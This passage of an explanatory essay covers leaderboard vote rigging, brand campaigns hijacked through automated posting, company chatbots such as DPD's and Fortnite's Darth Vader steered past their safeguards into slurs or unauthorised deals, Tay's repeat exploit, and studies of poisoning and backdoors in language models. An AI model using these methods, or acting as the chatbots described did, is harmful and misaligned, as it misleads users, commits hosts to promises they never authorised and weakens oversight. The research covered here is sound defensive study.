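In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested how far someone could raise a chosen model's ranking. They added manipulated votes to a simulation built from about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, and cast no false votes on the live site.

An obvious strategy is to wait for the chosen model to appear and then vote for it. Chatbot Arena had more than 190 models at the time, so each appeared in only about one per cent of comparisons. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues had earlier found that raising a model one place this way could take more than 10,000 interactions with the site, or over 20,000 for a model near the top.

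Min and colleagues voted in every comparison, including those between two other models, and chose the vote that would most help the model they were promoting. In an idealised test in which they knew all the models' identities, 20,000 manipulated votes raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with about four when they voted only in comparisons that included it. In some cases a few hundred votes were enough to improve a model's ranking.

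The researchers also tested dilution by adding up to 100,000 votes from ordinary users. The manipulator lost only about one place on average. Ordinary users have no shared aim, so many of their votes cancel each other out, while the manipulator's votes all favor the same outcome.

A more realistic simulation, with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, required the manipulator to guess which models had written the answers. The average gain was about five places for a manipulator with the past voting records and three for one with only the published scores. These gains are less dramatic, but a few places can matter a lot to a company that wants to advertise its rank.

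Some defences worked against crude manipulation. Suspending users who kept casting the same kind of vote removed about 80 per cent of the gain from one simple strategy. A statistical test also detected voters whose choices differed too much from normal voting, but manipulators could avoid detection by voting normally part of the time. Checks on individual users are even weaker when one person controls many accounts.

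Min and colleagues tried filtering votes rather than voters, discarding any vote that contradicted a strong pattern in past results. Even with the strictest version of the filter, attackers could move a model up six or seven places. The filter makes a leaderboard harder to rig, but it would also discard honest votes from people who thought the weaker model had given the better answer, so the leaderboard would be slower to correct mistaken rankings.

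### Honest votes that still distort the ranking

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, showed that manipulators may not need to cast a dishonest vote. They used more than 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models to test three ways to promote a model: strategic voting, strategic prompting and strategic nomination.

Their explanation relies on earlier work showing that Bradley-Terry in effect carries out a Borda count. In this voting system, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every candidate ranked below it. Suppose three voters prefer B to A and two prefer A to B. B wins by three points to two. Then someone nominates C. The three supporters of B rank them B, A, C, and the two supporters of A rank them A, C, B. A now has seven points and B has six, so A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A or B is better.

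A company could raise its model's rank on a leaderboard by submitting extra models that lose to its own model but beat its rivals, a tactic called strategic nomination. Fleisig and colleagues found that adding ten copies of the most helpful existing model could raise another model by up to 15 places, from 19th to fourth. Most gains were between one and seven places.

Strategic voting, the method Min and colleagues had studied, raised models by up to 20 places when the researchers added up to 10,000 manipulated votes, about ten per cent of the total. A gain of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. A simpler rule for choosing votes, which required far fewer resources, raised models by up to 15 places and was better at getting them into the top five.

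In strategic prompting, people choose questions on subjects or in languages that suit a particular model, then vote honestly for the better answer. This also raised models by up to 15 places, and as few as 500 extra prompts could change a ranking. Adding comparisons in Hungarian, for example, moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. Like the chicken label in Henkel's contest, such votes break no obvious rule. A community of Hungarian speakers could have the same effect without trying to promote anything.

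When the researchers combined extra models with chosen prompts, one model rose 45 places, but that was the extreme case. Only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places.

The easiest models to move were those just below a cluster with slightly higher scores. As in the naming contest, a small number of votes can carry one competitor past many others when they are close together. Even without manipulation, including or excluding one company's models could shift other models by one to four places, although random variation explains part of this. A difference of two or three places on such a leaderboard may therefore mean very little.

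These results probably overstate how easy it would be to move Arena's main ranking of text models, which has more than five million votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. If two per cent were enough for a small gain, as in their data, an attacker would need about 100,000 votes. The TIME group entered twice that number by hand, but Arena's voters also have to submit prompts and get past its checks. Arena's programming and search rankings are more exposed because they had only around 100,000 votes each, about as many as in the study.

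### Arena's defences and the proposed ones

According to Min and colleagues, Arena already checks for automated activity and unusual voting patterns, removes repeated prompts and cancels votes if an answer reveals a model's name. It also offers rankings that correct for the length and style of answers, since either may sway voters. These corrections deal mainly with accidental bias, and in the simulations manipulation still worked on the ranking that corrects for length.

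Hiding the models' names does not reliably keep them anonymous. Fleisig and colleagues identified openly available models from their answers with more than 80 per cent precision, though they were less successful with models that companies keep on their own servers. For ethical reasons, neither research team tried to manipulate the live leaderboard, so their work doesn't show how many false votes Arena would catch or whether anyone has rigged the rankings.

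Min and colleagues told Arena's team about the risk of manipulation in September 2024, four months before publishing. Wei-Lin Chiang and Anastasios Angelopoulos, who helped create Chatbot Arena, co-wrote Huang's study, which proposed ways to detect manipulation. Arena has separately published a reply to Shivalika Singh and colleagues, who argued that private testing before release gave some developers an unfair advantage. That dispute is about how Arena treats companies, so better checks on voters would not resolve it.

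Fleisig and colleagues recommend that leaderboards verify voters' accounts, look for people whose votes consistently help one model, and stop users from viewing many comparisons without voting. Verification would make it harder for one person to pose as many voters. It would be less effective against a large group of real people, particularly if each cast only a few strategic votes.

To limit strategic nomination, a leaderboard could refuse to accept many similar models at once. The researchers also tested a change to the scoring, based on a system in which a voter's first choice gets one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. Extra candidates near the bottom then matter less. As a rough comparison, Nauru uses this system and Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, and political scientists have found that the same tactics seem far less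 effective in Nauru. On the leaderboard data, the change reduced the largest possible gain from extra models from 15 places to eight. However, the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the change does not make the ranking secure.

A leaderboard could counter strategic prompting by sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group equal weight. A flood of Hungarian prompts would then change only the Hungarian result. But Hungarian would count as much as English, so a few people could gain a lot of influence by dominating the vote in a language in which few others vote. To prevent this, the operator would have to set a minimum number of votes for each group or give smaller groups less weight, and either choice would affect which models rank highest.

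### When votes select or train a model

A false ranking can mislead people who are choosing a model, and Fleisig and colleagues note that rankings also influence publicity, funding and developers' revenue. A developer takes a further risk if it uses public votes to decide which version of its own model to release, because the vote between two versions from the same company is likely to be close. If 10,000 users split 5,050 to 4,950, a group can reverse the decision by adding 101 votes for the losing version, and every customer then gets the version the group chose.

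Developers also commonly use comparisons of this kind to train a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer and then scores another model's answers during training. Reward models often use the Bradley-Terry formula too, so strategic votes could in principle distort them in much the same way. Neither Min nor Fleisig trained a model on manipulated votes, so their results can't show how large the effect would be.

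False votes could have wider effects on a reward model than on a leaderboard. A false vote on Arena changes the scores of particular models, but a reward model learns from the answers and applies what it has learned to questions that nobody voted on. If a group always voted for one company's model, and that model tended to write long, flattering answers, the reward model might learn to favour length and flattery in general. A leaderboard operator that discovers the false votes can delete them and recalculate the scores, but a developer may have to retrain its model.

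Prompts chosen by manipulators can bias tests even after the votes have been removed. Fleisig and colleagues point out that if a developer reuses Arena's prompts to test new models, prompts chosen to favour one model will also favour others like it. Checking only for false votes would miss this, because each vote may have been an honest judgement of the two answers.

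## Publishing or speaking automatically in the host's name

A single false vote rarely changes a ranking, but a single contribution can embarrass a host whose system publishes or answers automatically, because the system puts the host's name on the result before anyone at the company has seen it.

When a system publishes automatically in the host's name, a contributor can borrow the host's endorsement. The contributor supplies the content and a machine adds the host's logo, voice or approval, without anyone deciding whether the two belong together. Newspapers often print photographs of murderers without offending anyone, and a footballer saying "Nice selfie" is harmless by itself. The combination causes the offence, so a host that checks the photograph and the message separately may find no fault with either.

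A contest site that displays public entries also puts unwelcome material under the host's name, but visitors can usually see that a stranger sent it in. A borrowed endorsement seems to come from the host itself.

### Walkers and the selfies

In May 2017, a Walkers campaign offered tickets to the Champions League final, the biggest match in European club football. To enter, people posted a selfie on Twitter with the hashtag #WalkersWave. Software inserted the selfie into a video starring Gary Lineker, the retired footballer who advertises the company's crisps, and Walkers' official account posted it.

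Digital Strategy Consulting's *Walkers pulls interactive selfie ad after Twitter sabotage* describes the ad, in which Lineker thanked the sender for "joining the Walkers wave", looked at the photograph in a frame he was holding and said "Nice selfie". The face then appeared on the head of a football fan doing a Mexican wave in the stadium in Cardiff. Walkers also planned to show the selfies on big screens outside the real stadium, according to The42.

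Lineker had recorded his lines in advance, so he praised whoever was in the frame. People sent in photos of the serial killers Fred West and Harold Shipman, and of Joseph Stalin. Marketing Dive (2017) repeats a guess by the trade magazine *Adweek* that the software checked whether each image contained a face but not whose face it was. If so, a police mugshot would have passed easily, since it shows a face clearly from the front.

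Walkers first deleted the worst videos one at a time, but users had already saved copies. It then stopped the campaign and apologised for "irresponsible & offensive posts", adding that it was "equally upset". The apology blamed the people who had sent the pictures, although Walkers' own account had posted the videos. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Playing with fire* (2017) called it "a huge leap of faith" to entrust Twitter users with the company's logo and Lineker's face.

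### Coca-Cola's cheerful pictures

In February 2015, after a Super Bowl advertisement about making the internet a more positive place, Coca-Cola asked people to reply to negative tweets with the hashtag #MakeItHappy. Its software rearranged the text of each negative tweet into a picture, such as a dog, a smiling mouse or dancing bananas, and Coca-Cola's account posted the picture with an automatic caption. Mediaite's *Coke Ends #MakeItHappy Campaign After Gawker’s Hitler Trolling* (2015) reproduces the caption, in which the company announced that it had turned "the hate you found into something happy" and asked people to share it.

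The picture still contained the hateful words. One of the dogs was made of a white nationalist slogan, and Max Read of the media site Gawker wrote that it was "disconcerting" to see Coca-Cola post the slogan in any shape. Accounts differ on where the slogan came from. MediaPost's *Coke Suspends Automated Campaign After Being Tricked Into Tweeting From 'Mein Kampf'* reports that Gawker tweeted it, while JTA (2015), a Jewish news agency, reports that Gawker came across it.

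Adam Pash, who ran Gawker's Editorial Labs, then built a program that tweeted lines from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* with the #MakeItHappy hashtag, and Coca-Cola's software turned them into pictures. This went on for several hours before Coca-Cola's social media team noticed and stopped it, according to The Drum's *Coca-Cola scraps #MakeItHappy Twitter promo following Gawker hijack* (2015).

Coca-Cola answered that a program built to spread hate was "a perfect example of the pervasive online negativity" it had wanted to address. JTA was somewhat sympathetic, remarking that Gawker had apparently not taken the time to understand the campaign. Coca-Cola had asked for hateful tweets and could hardly be blamed for receiving them, but it didn't have to repeat them. A drawing of a dog that used none of the original words would have made the same point, and Gawker would have had nothing to quote. Filtering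 out hateful text would have made little sense here, because it would have removed much of what the campaign had asked for.

### Chatbots that speak for a company

In both campaigns, the contributor had to supply the offensive material. Some chatbots can be used the same way, as when Microsoft's Tay repeated users' words on request. But a language model can also write offensive material itself, so the contributor only has to steer it toward doing so.

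In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, got its chatbot to agree to sell him a new Tahoe SUV for one dollar. A month later, Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, asked the delivery company DPD's chatbot to help find a missing parcel. When it couldn't, he asked it to exaggerate its hatred of DPD. According to *How an AI Concierge Cost a Brand $30 Billion*, it called DPD the worst delivery company in the world and wrote a poem about how useless it was. It also swore at him cheerfully while promising to be as helpful as possible.

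According to Fortune (2024), DPD said it had used AI in its chatbot for years, that an error had occurred after an update the day before, and that it had immediately disabled the AI part. The update may explain why nothing stopped the chatbot, but the chatbot was also doing what a customer had asked. Beauchamp's screenshots were funny because the insults came from DPD itself, while everyday insults from customers attract little notice.

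### Darth Vader in Fortnite

A much larger test came on 16 May 2025, when Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its online game Fortnite. Players who defeated him could recruit him to their squad and talk to him through their microphones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model wrote his replies, and software from ElevenLabs spoke them in a copy of the voice of James Earl Jones, who had played Vader in the *Star Wars* films and died in 2024. Vader was therefore speaking in the name of Disney, which owns the character, and of Jones, as well as Epic. Jones's family had approved the use of his voice, saying in Disney's announcement that he had wanted "fans of all ages" to go on hearing it.

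Epic had prepared for trouble. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes three layers of safeguards:

- Gemini has safety settings that a developer can adjust.
- Epic wrote system instructions, a text that the model receives along with the conversation and that sets out how it should behave. Someone who examined the game's code found that they ruled out politics and sexual language, among other subjects.
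- Epic added filters to stop replies that broke Fortnite's rules or could harm players.

If a player kept trying to make Vader misbehave, Vader left the squad, and the player couldn't recruit him again in that session. Children under 13 needed a parent's permission to talk to him.

Fortnite's AI-powered Darth Vader went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time. By 8:30, a clip of him swearing was circulating, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025). A streamer, Loserfruit, had sworn at him while asking what he ate, and he repeated her words while telling her that such vulgarity was unbecoming. About 40 minutes later, another user posted a clip in which Vader used a homophobic slur. The player had steered the conversation to a subject where the same word has an innocent meaning.

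In the first clip, Vader was objecting to bad language, roughly as Epic would have wanted, but that made no difference to listeners, who heard Jones's voice swear. A check on the meaning of the reply might have passed it as a rebuke, while a list of forbidden words should have caught it. But PC Gamer found signs that players could also get Vader to say joke names that look ordinary in writing but sound obscene when spoken. Gemini wrote the text and ElevenLabs turned it into speech, so a filter that checked only the text, such as a word list, could have missed those names.

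Nintendo Life reports that Epic told the gaming site Kotaku it had issued a hotfix, an urgent software fix, within 30 minutes of the swearing. Epic announced the fix publicly at 11:19, almost three hours after the first clip began circulating. It may have made the fix long before announcing it, but only Epic can confirm the 30 minutes. Epic said that the swearing "shouldn't happen again" and made another fix for the slur, explaining that Vader had been replying to the player's prompt.

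Players kept finding new ways around the safeguards. Kotaku reports that they got Vader to say slurs after Epic had removed the swear words, and PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) mentions racist slurs as well as homophobic ones. Epic's two announced fixes each dealt with something Vader had already said in a public clip, so players who wanted a clip of their own had reason to try something else.

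Some of the clips contained no forbidden words. Vader told one player that his performance suggested he was adopted. He called Spanish a useful language for smugglers, apparently because Epic had limited him to English and he had to refuse a request in character. Near a Jeep officially licensed for the game, he asked a player whether it was uninspiring. When the player said yes, Vader replied, "Then I see little purpose in it, apprentice."

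A scriptwriter might have given a film villain any of these lines. The last one was a problem because Vader delivered it beside a partner's product, and the remark about Spanish was a problem because it seemed to come from a game with players all over the world. To catch such replies, a filter would have to account for who is speaking, to whom, and what appears next to them.

It is unclear how much harm this did. Game File suggested that people's attempts to test what they could make Vader say might be both effective marketing for Fortnite and a risk to Epic's promises to its partners. In June 2025 Epic and Disney presented Vader on stage as a "historic moment for video games", without showing the swearing or the slur, according to Kotaku. They also went ahead with their plans for AI characters, announcing that other people would soon be able to create them for the game.

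Epic had said that it would not use players' conversations with Vader to train AI models, so nothing one player said changed the model for the next, though players could learn from one another's clips. Some coverage was therefore misleading when it described players as teaching Vader to swear.

### What a host can check in advance

Walkers and Coca-Cola used templates, in which most of the result is fixed and the contributor fills in the rest. Some templates leave so little open that the host can check every possible result. If a company lets people combine one of 10 pictures with one of 20 captions, an employee can look at all 200 combinations before the launch.

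Walkers could not do this, because people could send any photograph they liked. But it knew exactly what Lineker would say about each one, so before the launch it could have considered how the video would look with the worst possible face in it. Each selfie also produced only one video. If 5,000 people had entered, an employee spending five seconds on each photograph could have checked them all in about seven hours, a small expense for a campaign that had hired a television star.

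A chatbot has far more possible outputs. If a model chose among only five plausible tokens at each step, a 20-token reply could take 5^20 forms, or about 95 trillion. Most would be harmless and many would mean the same thing, but the host can't read them all to find the harmful ones. The model's choices also depend on the earlier conversation, and a reply that is fine after one question may be offensive after another. Testers can only try a sample of conversations. An employee can't approve each reply before the chatbot sends it, because a player in the middle of a game expects an answer within seconds.

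A language model does have one advantage over a template, which is that it can refuse. Lineker's video praised every face it was given, whereas a model can recognise many offensive requests and turn them down. This makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but a popular chatbot faces a great many attempts. If one in 10,000 succeeds and players make 10,000 attempts, the probability of at least one success is:

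1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

With 50,000 attempts, the chance is over 99 per cent. These figures are invented, and the formula assumes the attempts are independent. In Fortnite they were not independent, because players could watch a clip and build on what had worked.

### How many people it takes

In the naming contest with 10,000 honest voters, a group needed 401 votes to win. Getting an AI system to endorse something in the host's name takes only one successful attempt and a way to show the result to other people, and nobody has to agree on a target beforehand.

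One Gawker employee and his program were enough to get *Mein Kampf* onto Coca-Cola's account, although other people were misusing the campaign too. In Fortnite, many players tried to make the AI Darth Vader swear. DBLTAP's *Predictably, Fortnite's AI Darth Vader is already swearing* (2025) described them on the first morning as "basically competing against each other". Loserfruit's clip showed the other players that it was possible, and each new clip gave them something to outdo. They coordinated by imitating each other, as people did with #myNYPD, but they had no shared grievance.

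Beauchamp prompted the chatbot's replies on his own, and other users of X made fun of DPD after he posted his screenshots. Since a hijack takes several contributors, the DPD case is a prank by one customer rather than a hijack. The distinction would have mattered little to DPD, which had to switch off the chatbot either way.

The number of people misusing a system matters more when the host tries to stop them. Blocking one customer may be enough if only one is trying. Epic's rule that Vader would leave players who kept provoking him could discourage persistence, but it didn't stop a player who succeeded early or keep others from copying that player.

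Private replies also do more damage when someone shares them without the rest of the conversation. The person who got Darth Vader to say a slur knows how much work it took, but someone who sees a 15-second clip may know only that he said it. Epic tried to supply the missing context by explaining that he had been replying to a prompt, but the explanation reached people after they had heard the clip.

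### Company chatbots in 2026

In March 2026 someone got the customer service chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle to answer questions about computer programming. Chipotle fixed it, and most commenters joked about it. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) considers this a minor embarrassment and argues that such an incident becomes serious only if it involves prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. This seems right for Chipotle, though the list leaves out cases such as a children's favourite using slurs.

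Chatbots are vulnerable to manipulation over prices. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a social media post about a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British company's chatbot to invent a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80 per cent, the chatbot produced a coupon code, and the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the company cancelled. This was not a hijack, because the customer wanted cheap goods rather than an audience. But as in the Chevrolet prank, the customer supplied the terms and the chatbot agreed to them in the company's name.

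The company may legally have to keep such a promise. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a business can be bound by someone it has allowed to look like its representative, even if that person had no permission to make the deal. A customer who sees a discount in a chatbot's first reply has a reasonable case for believing it, but one who has spent an hour pushing for it may find it harder to claim that the offer looked genuine.

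Chatbots can also embarrass a company when no user is trying to manipulate them. Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, unsettled customers by telling them about its mother. The Robin Report's *Woolworths' Chatbot Went Rogue* blames the company's attempt to give Olive a personality. A strange reply therefore doesn't prove that someone manipulated the chatbot, and a host has to read the rest of the conversation to find out.

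Since 30 July 2026, Epic has also let outside developers publish their own Fortnite games with AI characters. Developers write the characters' personalities and players then talk to them, so both groups could misuse Epic's name. Under the rules in Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026), developers may not create characters that give medical guidance or act as romantic partners, or design characters to get around the safety systems. Developers who break these rules can lose their accounts.

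Epic has also locked the voices and personalities of some of its own characters, including Peely, a walking banana, so developers can't rewrite them. Players can still try to provoke bad replies in conversation. The new voices come from actors who agreed to this use, so a bad reply is less likely to be in the voice of a famous actor who has died.

When a player reports a character's reply, Epic Games receives a text log of the conversation to help it improve the safeguards. It does not otherwise store transcripts. This protects players' privacy, but Epic depends heavily on reports from people who object to what they hear. Players who deliberately get a character to swear are more likely to post the clip than to report it.

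## Systems that learn from their users

When a chatbot says something offensive, people often conclude that its users taught it to. That can mean three different things, and each needs a different fix.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In repetition, the chatbot copies the sentence because the user asked it to. In steering, the claim influences an answer later in the same conversation, because the model bases its next words on all the text so far. In a lasting change, training alters the model's weights, and another user who asks for the capital of Australia the following week is also told that it is Sydney.

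A screenshot of one reply usually isn't enough to show that users have lastingly changed a system. Someone has to ask the same question from another account, in a fresh conversation, and rule out a retrieved web page as the source of the answer. It also helps to know how the system answered before the suspected change, since it may have made the same mistake from the start.

### What Tay repeated

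On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American, on Twitter and two messaging apps. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, some praising Hitler or calling for genocide, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

The usual account is that Tay learned racist language from its users. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reported that racist remarks were "absorbed into Tay's AI as part of her learning process". PromptRiskDB, which reproduces an entry from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, adds that Tay then repeated the language unprompted to innocent users. Microsoft had encouraged this view of Tay before the launch, when one of its researchers told BuzzFeed News, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets."

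Much of the evidence suggests that Tay was simply repeating its users. If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay copied whatever the user sent next. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) examined tens of thousands of Tay's messages and found that the offensive ones were almost always dictated this way. Users then took a screenshot of only Tay's reply, which made it look like Tay's own opinion.

In a 2016 post on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space, George Mason University doctoral student Russell Thomas traced how the trick spread. Users of 4chan, the message board whose users had hijacked the TIME poll, started a thread about Tay at 11 a.m. and spent hours provoking it more or less at random. At about 4:50 p.m. a Twitter user accidentally discovered the repeat function, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. Thomas first wrote that the dictated phrases had entered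 Tay's language system, where it could reuse them. He withdrew that claim after looking for later uses and finding none.

If users dictated most of Tay's offensive posts, Tay was more like the account that posted Coca-Cola's cheerful pictures than like a system that learns. In both cases, people supplied the words and an automatic account published them in the company's name.

### What nobody dictated

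The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) agrees that many of Tay's worst posts were copies of what users told it to say, but it also found unprompted ones. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". In the space of 15 hours, it both called feminism a "cult" and said it loved feminism. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) describes an obscene remark about Taylor Swift that Tay made to a reporter who had only doubted that it could summarise a Wikipedia article.

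These posts are also weak evidence of a lasting change. A chatbot that bases each reply on the message it receives may well praise feminism to one person and insult it to another. Thomas thought the Gervais reply came from a program combining loosely related words in a standard sentence pattern. Tay could have learned those associations from the public data Microsoft used to build it, before any hostile user wrote to it.

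If Tay had learned from the campaign, offensive replies should have become more common during the day, including in conversations with people who were not involved. Nobody seems to have published that comparison, which would be hard to interpret anyway because Microsoft's staff were apparently changing Tay's behaviour at the same time. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reported that after some users tried to win Tay over to Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game world, Tay began answering questions about it with almost identical condemnations.

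Microsoft gave two different explanations. It first said, in a statement quoted by The Verge, that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". A day later, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted to "a critical oversight". A vulnerability sounds more like the repeat function than like learning, but Microsoft did not identify it. The company also did not explain whether or how Tay updated itself from conversations during those 16 hours. Thomas and flyingpenguin's author could not settle this without access to Tay's code.

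Hostile users can cause lasting changes in a chatbot that learns from conversations. Thomas quotes a programmer whose own chatbot began making racist remarks a day or two after he switched it on. He used the logs to trace the problem to a single user. Months later, after many conversations with other people, the chatbot was much better but still occasionally said something racist. This is only an anecdote from an internet forum, but the programmer had logs and could watch what happened afterwards, which is more than anyone outside Microsoft had for Tay.

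### Grok and the "divisive facts"

On 21 June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, asked users of the social network X to reply with "divisive facts" to train the chatbot. He said he meant things that were politically incorrect but true. Some replies were false, including claims about vaccines and the Holocaust.

On 8 July Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk had earlier asked for provocative training material, but this does not establish that his request led to the posts.

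xAI gave a different explanation in a public apology on 12 July. It blamed an update to the software around the model, which it described as independent of the model itself. For 16 hours, outdated instructions had told Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people. According to xAI, this made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

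According to xAI, Grok's instructions and the posts it was given steered its responses, and the company removed the instructions rather than retrain the model. The explanation is plausible, but xAI was responsible for Grok and had an interest in blaming a few lines of text. Instructions can also only bring out what a model is already able to write, so xAI's explanation does not rule out a problem in the earlier training data.

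There appears to be no public evidence that xAI trained Grok on the replies to Musk's post. The June request invited anyone to contribute to a model, and some people replied with falsehoods, but the July posts do not show that those falsehoods affected the model's weights.

### What one user's ratings can do

Experiments can test for a lasting change more directly, because researchers control the training and can question the model before and after it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could poison a model through preference feedback, that is, make it give the answers the user wanted. Such a user can decide what to ask and how to rate the reply, but can't write the reply or edit the training data.

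Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an openly available model with seven billion parameters. One hostile user supplied 200 rated answers to poison the standard training set of 2,000 examples, and the other 1,800 represented ordinary feedback. The hostile user wanted the model to treat invented facts about imaginary creatures or false financial news as true, or to write code with a security flaw.

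The researchers first established an upper bound by putting the false answers directly into the training data. The model then chose the false claim in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 per cent of open ones. Although no ordinary user has this access, the result is informative because developers have often assumed that training on ratings changes a model's tone and style but not its factual knowledge.

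The results were more mixed when the hostile user could only ask questions and rate the answers.

| Aim | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Rose from 5% to between 51% and 65% | No effect in the standard test; 16% with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to about 81% | No effect in the standard test |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

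In a multiple-choice question, the model only has to pick the false claim from the options, but in an open question it has to produce the claim itself, as it would for most real users. On open questions about invented facts and false news, the model went back to its original answers even when 2,000 of the 5,000 training examples were poisoned.

Insecure code was easier to induce because the model could already write it, and the ratings only had to make it do so more often. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening an existing behavior takes less feedback than replacing existing knowledge with a new claim. If so, chatbot developers should worry more about a user encouraging a bad practice the model has already learned than about one inventing an animal.

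The choice of training method may also matter. With another common method, the researchers report figures of 11 per cent for multiple-choice questions and five per cent for open ones. These are much lower than those for the first method, although the researchers describe the effects of the two methods as comparable.

The models' scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the poisoning.

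### From 2,000 examples to a commercial chatbot

In the standard experiment, one hostile user provided a tenth of all the feedback. One user could not reach that share by accident at a large company. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a thousand of them rated one answer each week, the company would receive 500,000 ratings, and 200 hostile ratings would make up 0.04 per cent of the total.

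Hillel and colleagues also trained the model directly on the ratings. A company can discard odd or repetitive conversations before training, combine ratings with other signals, and test the new model before releasing it. The researchers acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not examine. They found that a user could get GPT-5, a commercial model, to produce the unwanted text in 43 per cent of attempts, but they did not train GPT-5 on any ratings. Their study shows that ratings can change what a small model presents as fact, but it does not establish whether one person could do this to ChatGPT.

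Hostile ratings can change a model's behaviour even when they make up a tiny share of the total. In the test with false financial news, mixing 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones did little to protect the model, which still chose the false story 73 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as before.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Most early research on poisoning training data also assumed that an attack's success depends on the share of the data the attacker controls. If so, larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more of it to control the same share.

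Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, including repeated runs. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text.

The researchers aimed to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Here the trigger was supposed to make the model write gibberish. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and considered a rise of more than 50 enough to make the text noticeably worse.

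The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly one in 29,000 of the smallest model's training tokens and one in 620,000 of the largest model's. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not appear to protect it.

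In a vote, by contrast, a group needs more votes as the crowd grows, because every honest vote for the leading name raises the total the group has to beat. A clean document about gardening doesn't compete with a poisoned one, because it doesn't contain the trigger and so doesn't teach the model a different response to it. Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for ratings: the hostile ones all push in the same direction, while most ordinary ones concern something else.

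A larger model may also learn more from each document, which could hide some of the protection that clean text provides. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this by training their two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. They also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 again made little difference.

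The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple backdoor and may not hold for every model or attack. More complicated behaviour may require more documents. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Another backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone. Clean text may therefore help more when it comes after the poisoned documents than when it is mixed in with them.

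### What happens after further training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives clean post-training. They trained models with up to four billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then post-trained them on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the finished model run a command the attacker chose.

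About 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1 per cent of the pre-training text, were enough for the backdoor to survive. With one kind of trigger, the largest model produced the unwanted command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests; with another, it did so on 10.5 per cent. Larger models were more vulnerable, and models trained without the poisoned text never produced the command.

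The researchers then reduced the amount of poison, using the less effective trigger and a single training run at each level. The success rate fell from 20 per cent to about one per cent. It was 1.4 per cent with 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly's team needed for a much stronger result.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Hu and colleagues planted a more complicated behaviour, which had to survive several further stages of training. They also kept the total amount of text the same, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the text fell together, and it is unclear which of the two mattered. Their results still show that a backdoor can survive clean post-training, and that an attacker may need far more than 250 documents to make it reliable.

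### When clean data helps, and when it makes things worse

Clean data does protect against some kinds of poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text when part of its training data is corrupted. They found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately follows

Δ = C × ε^a

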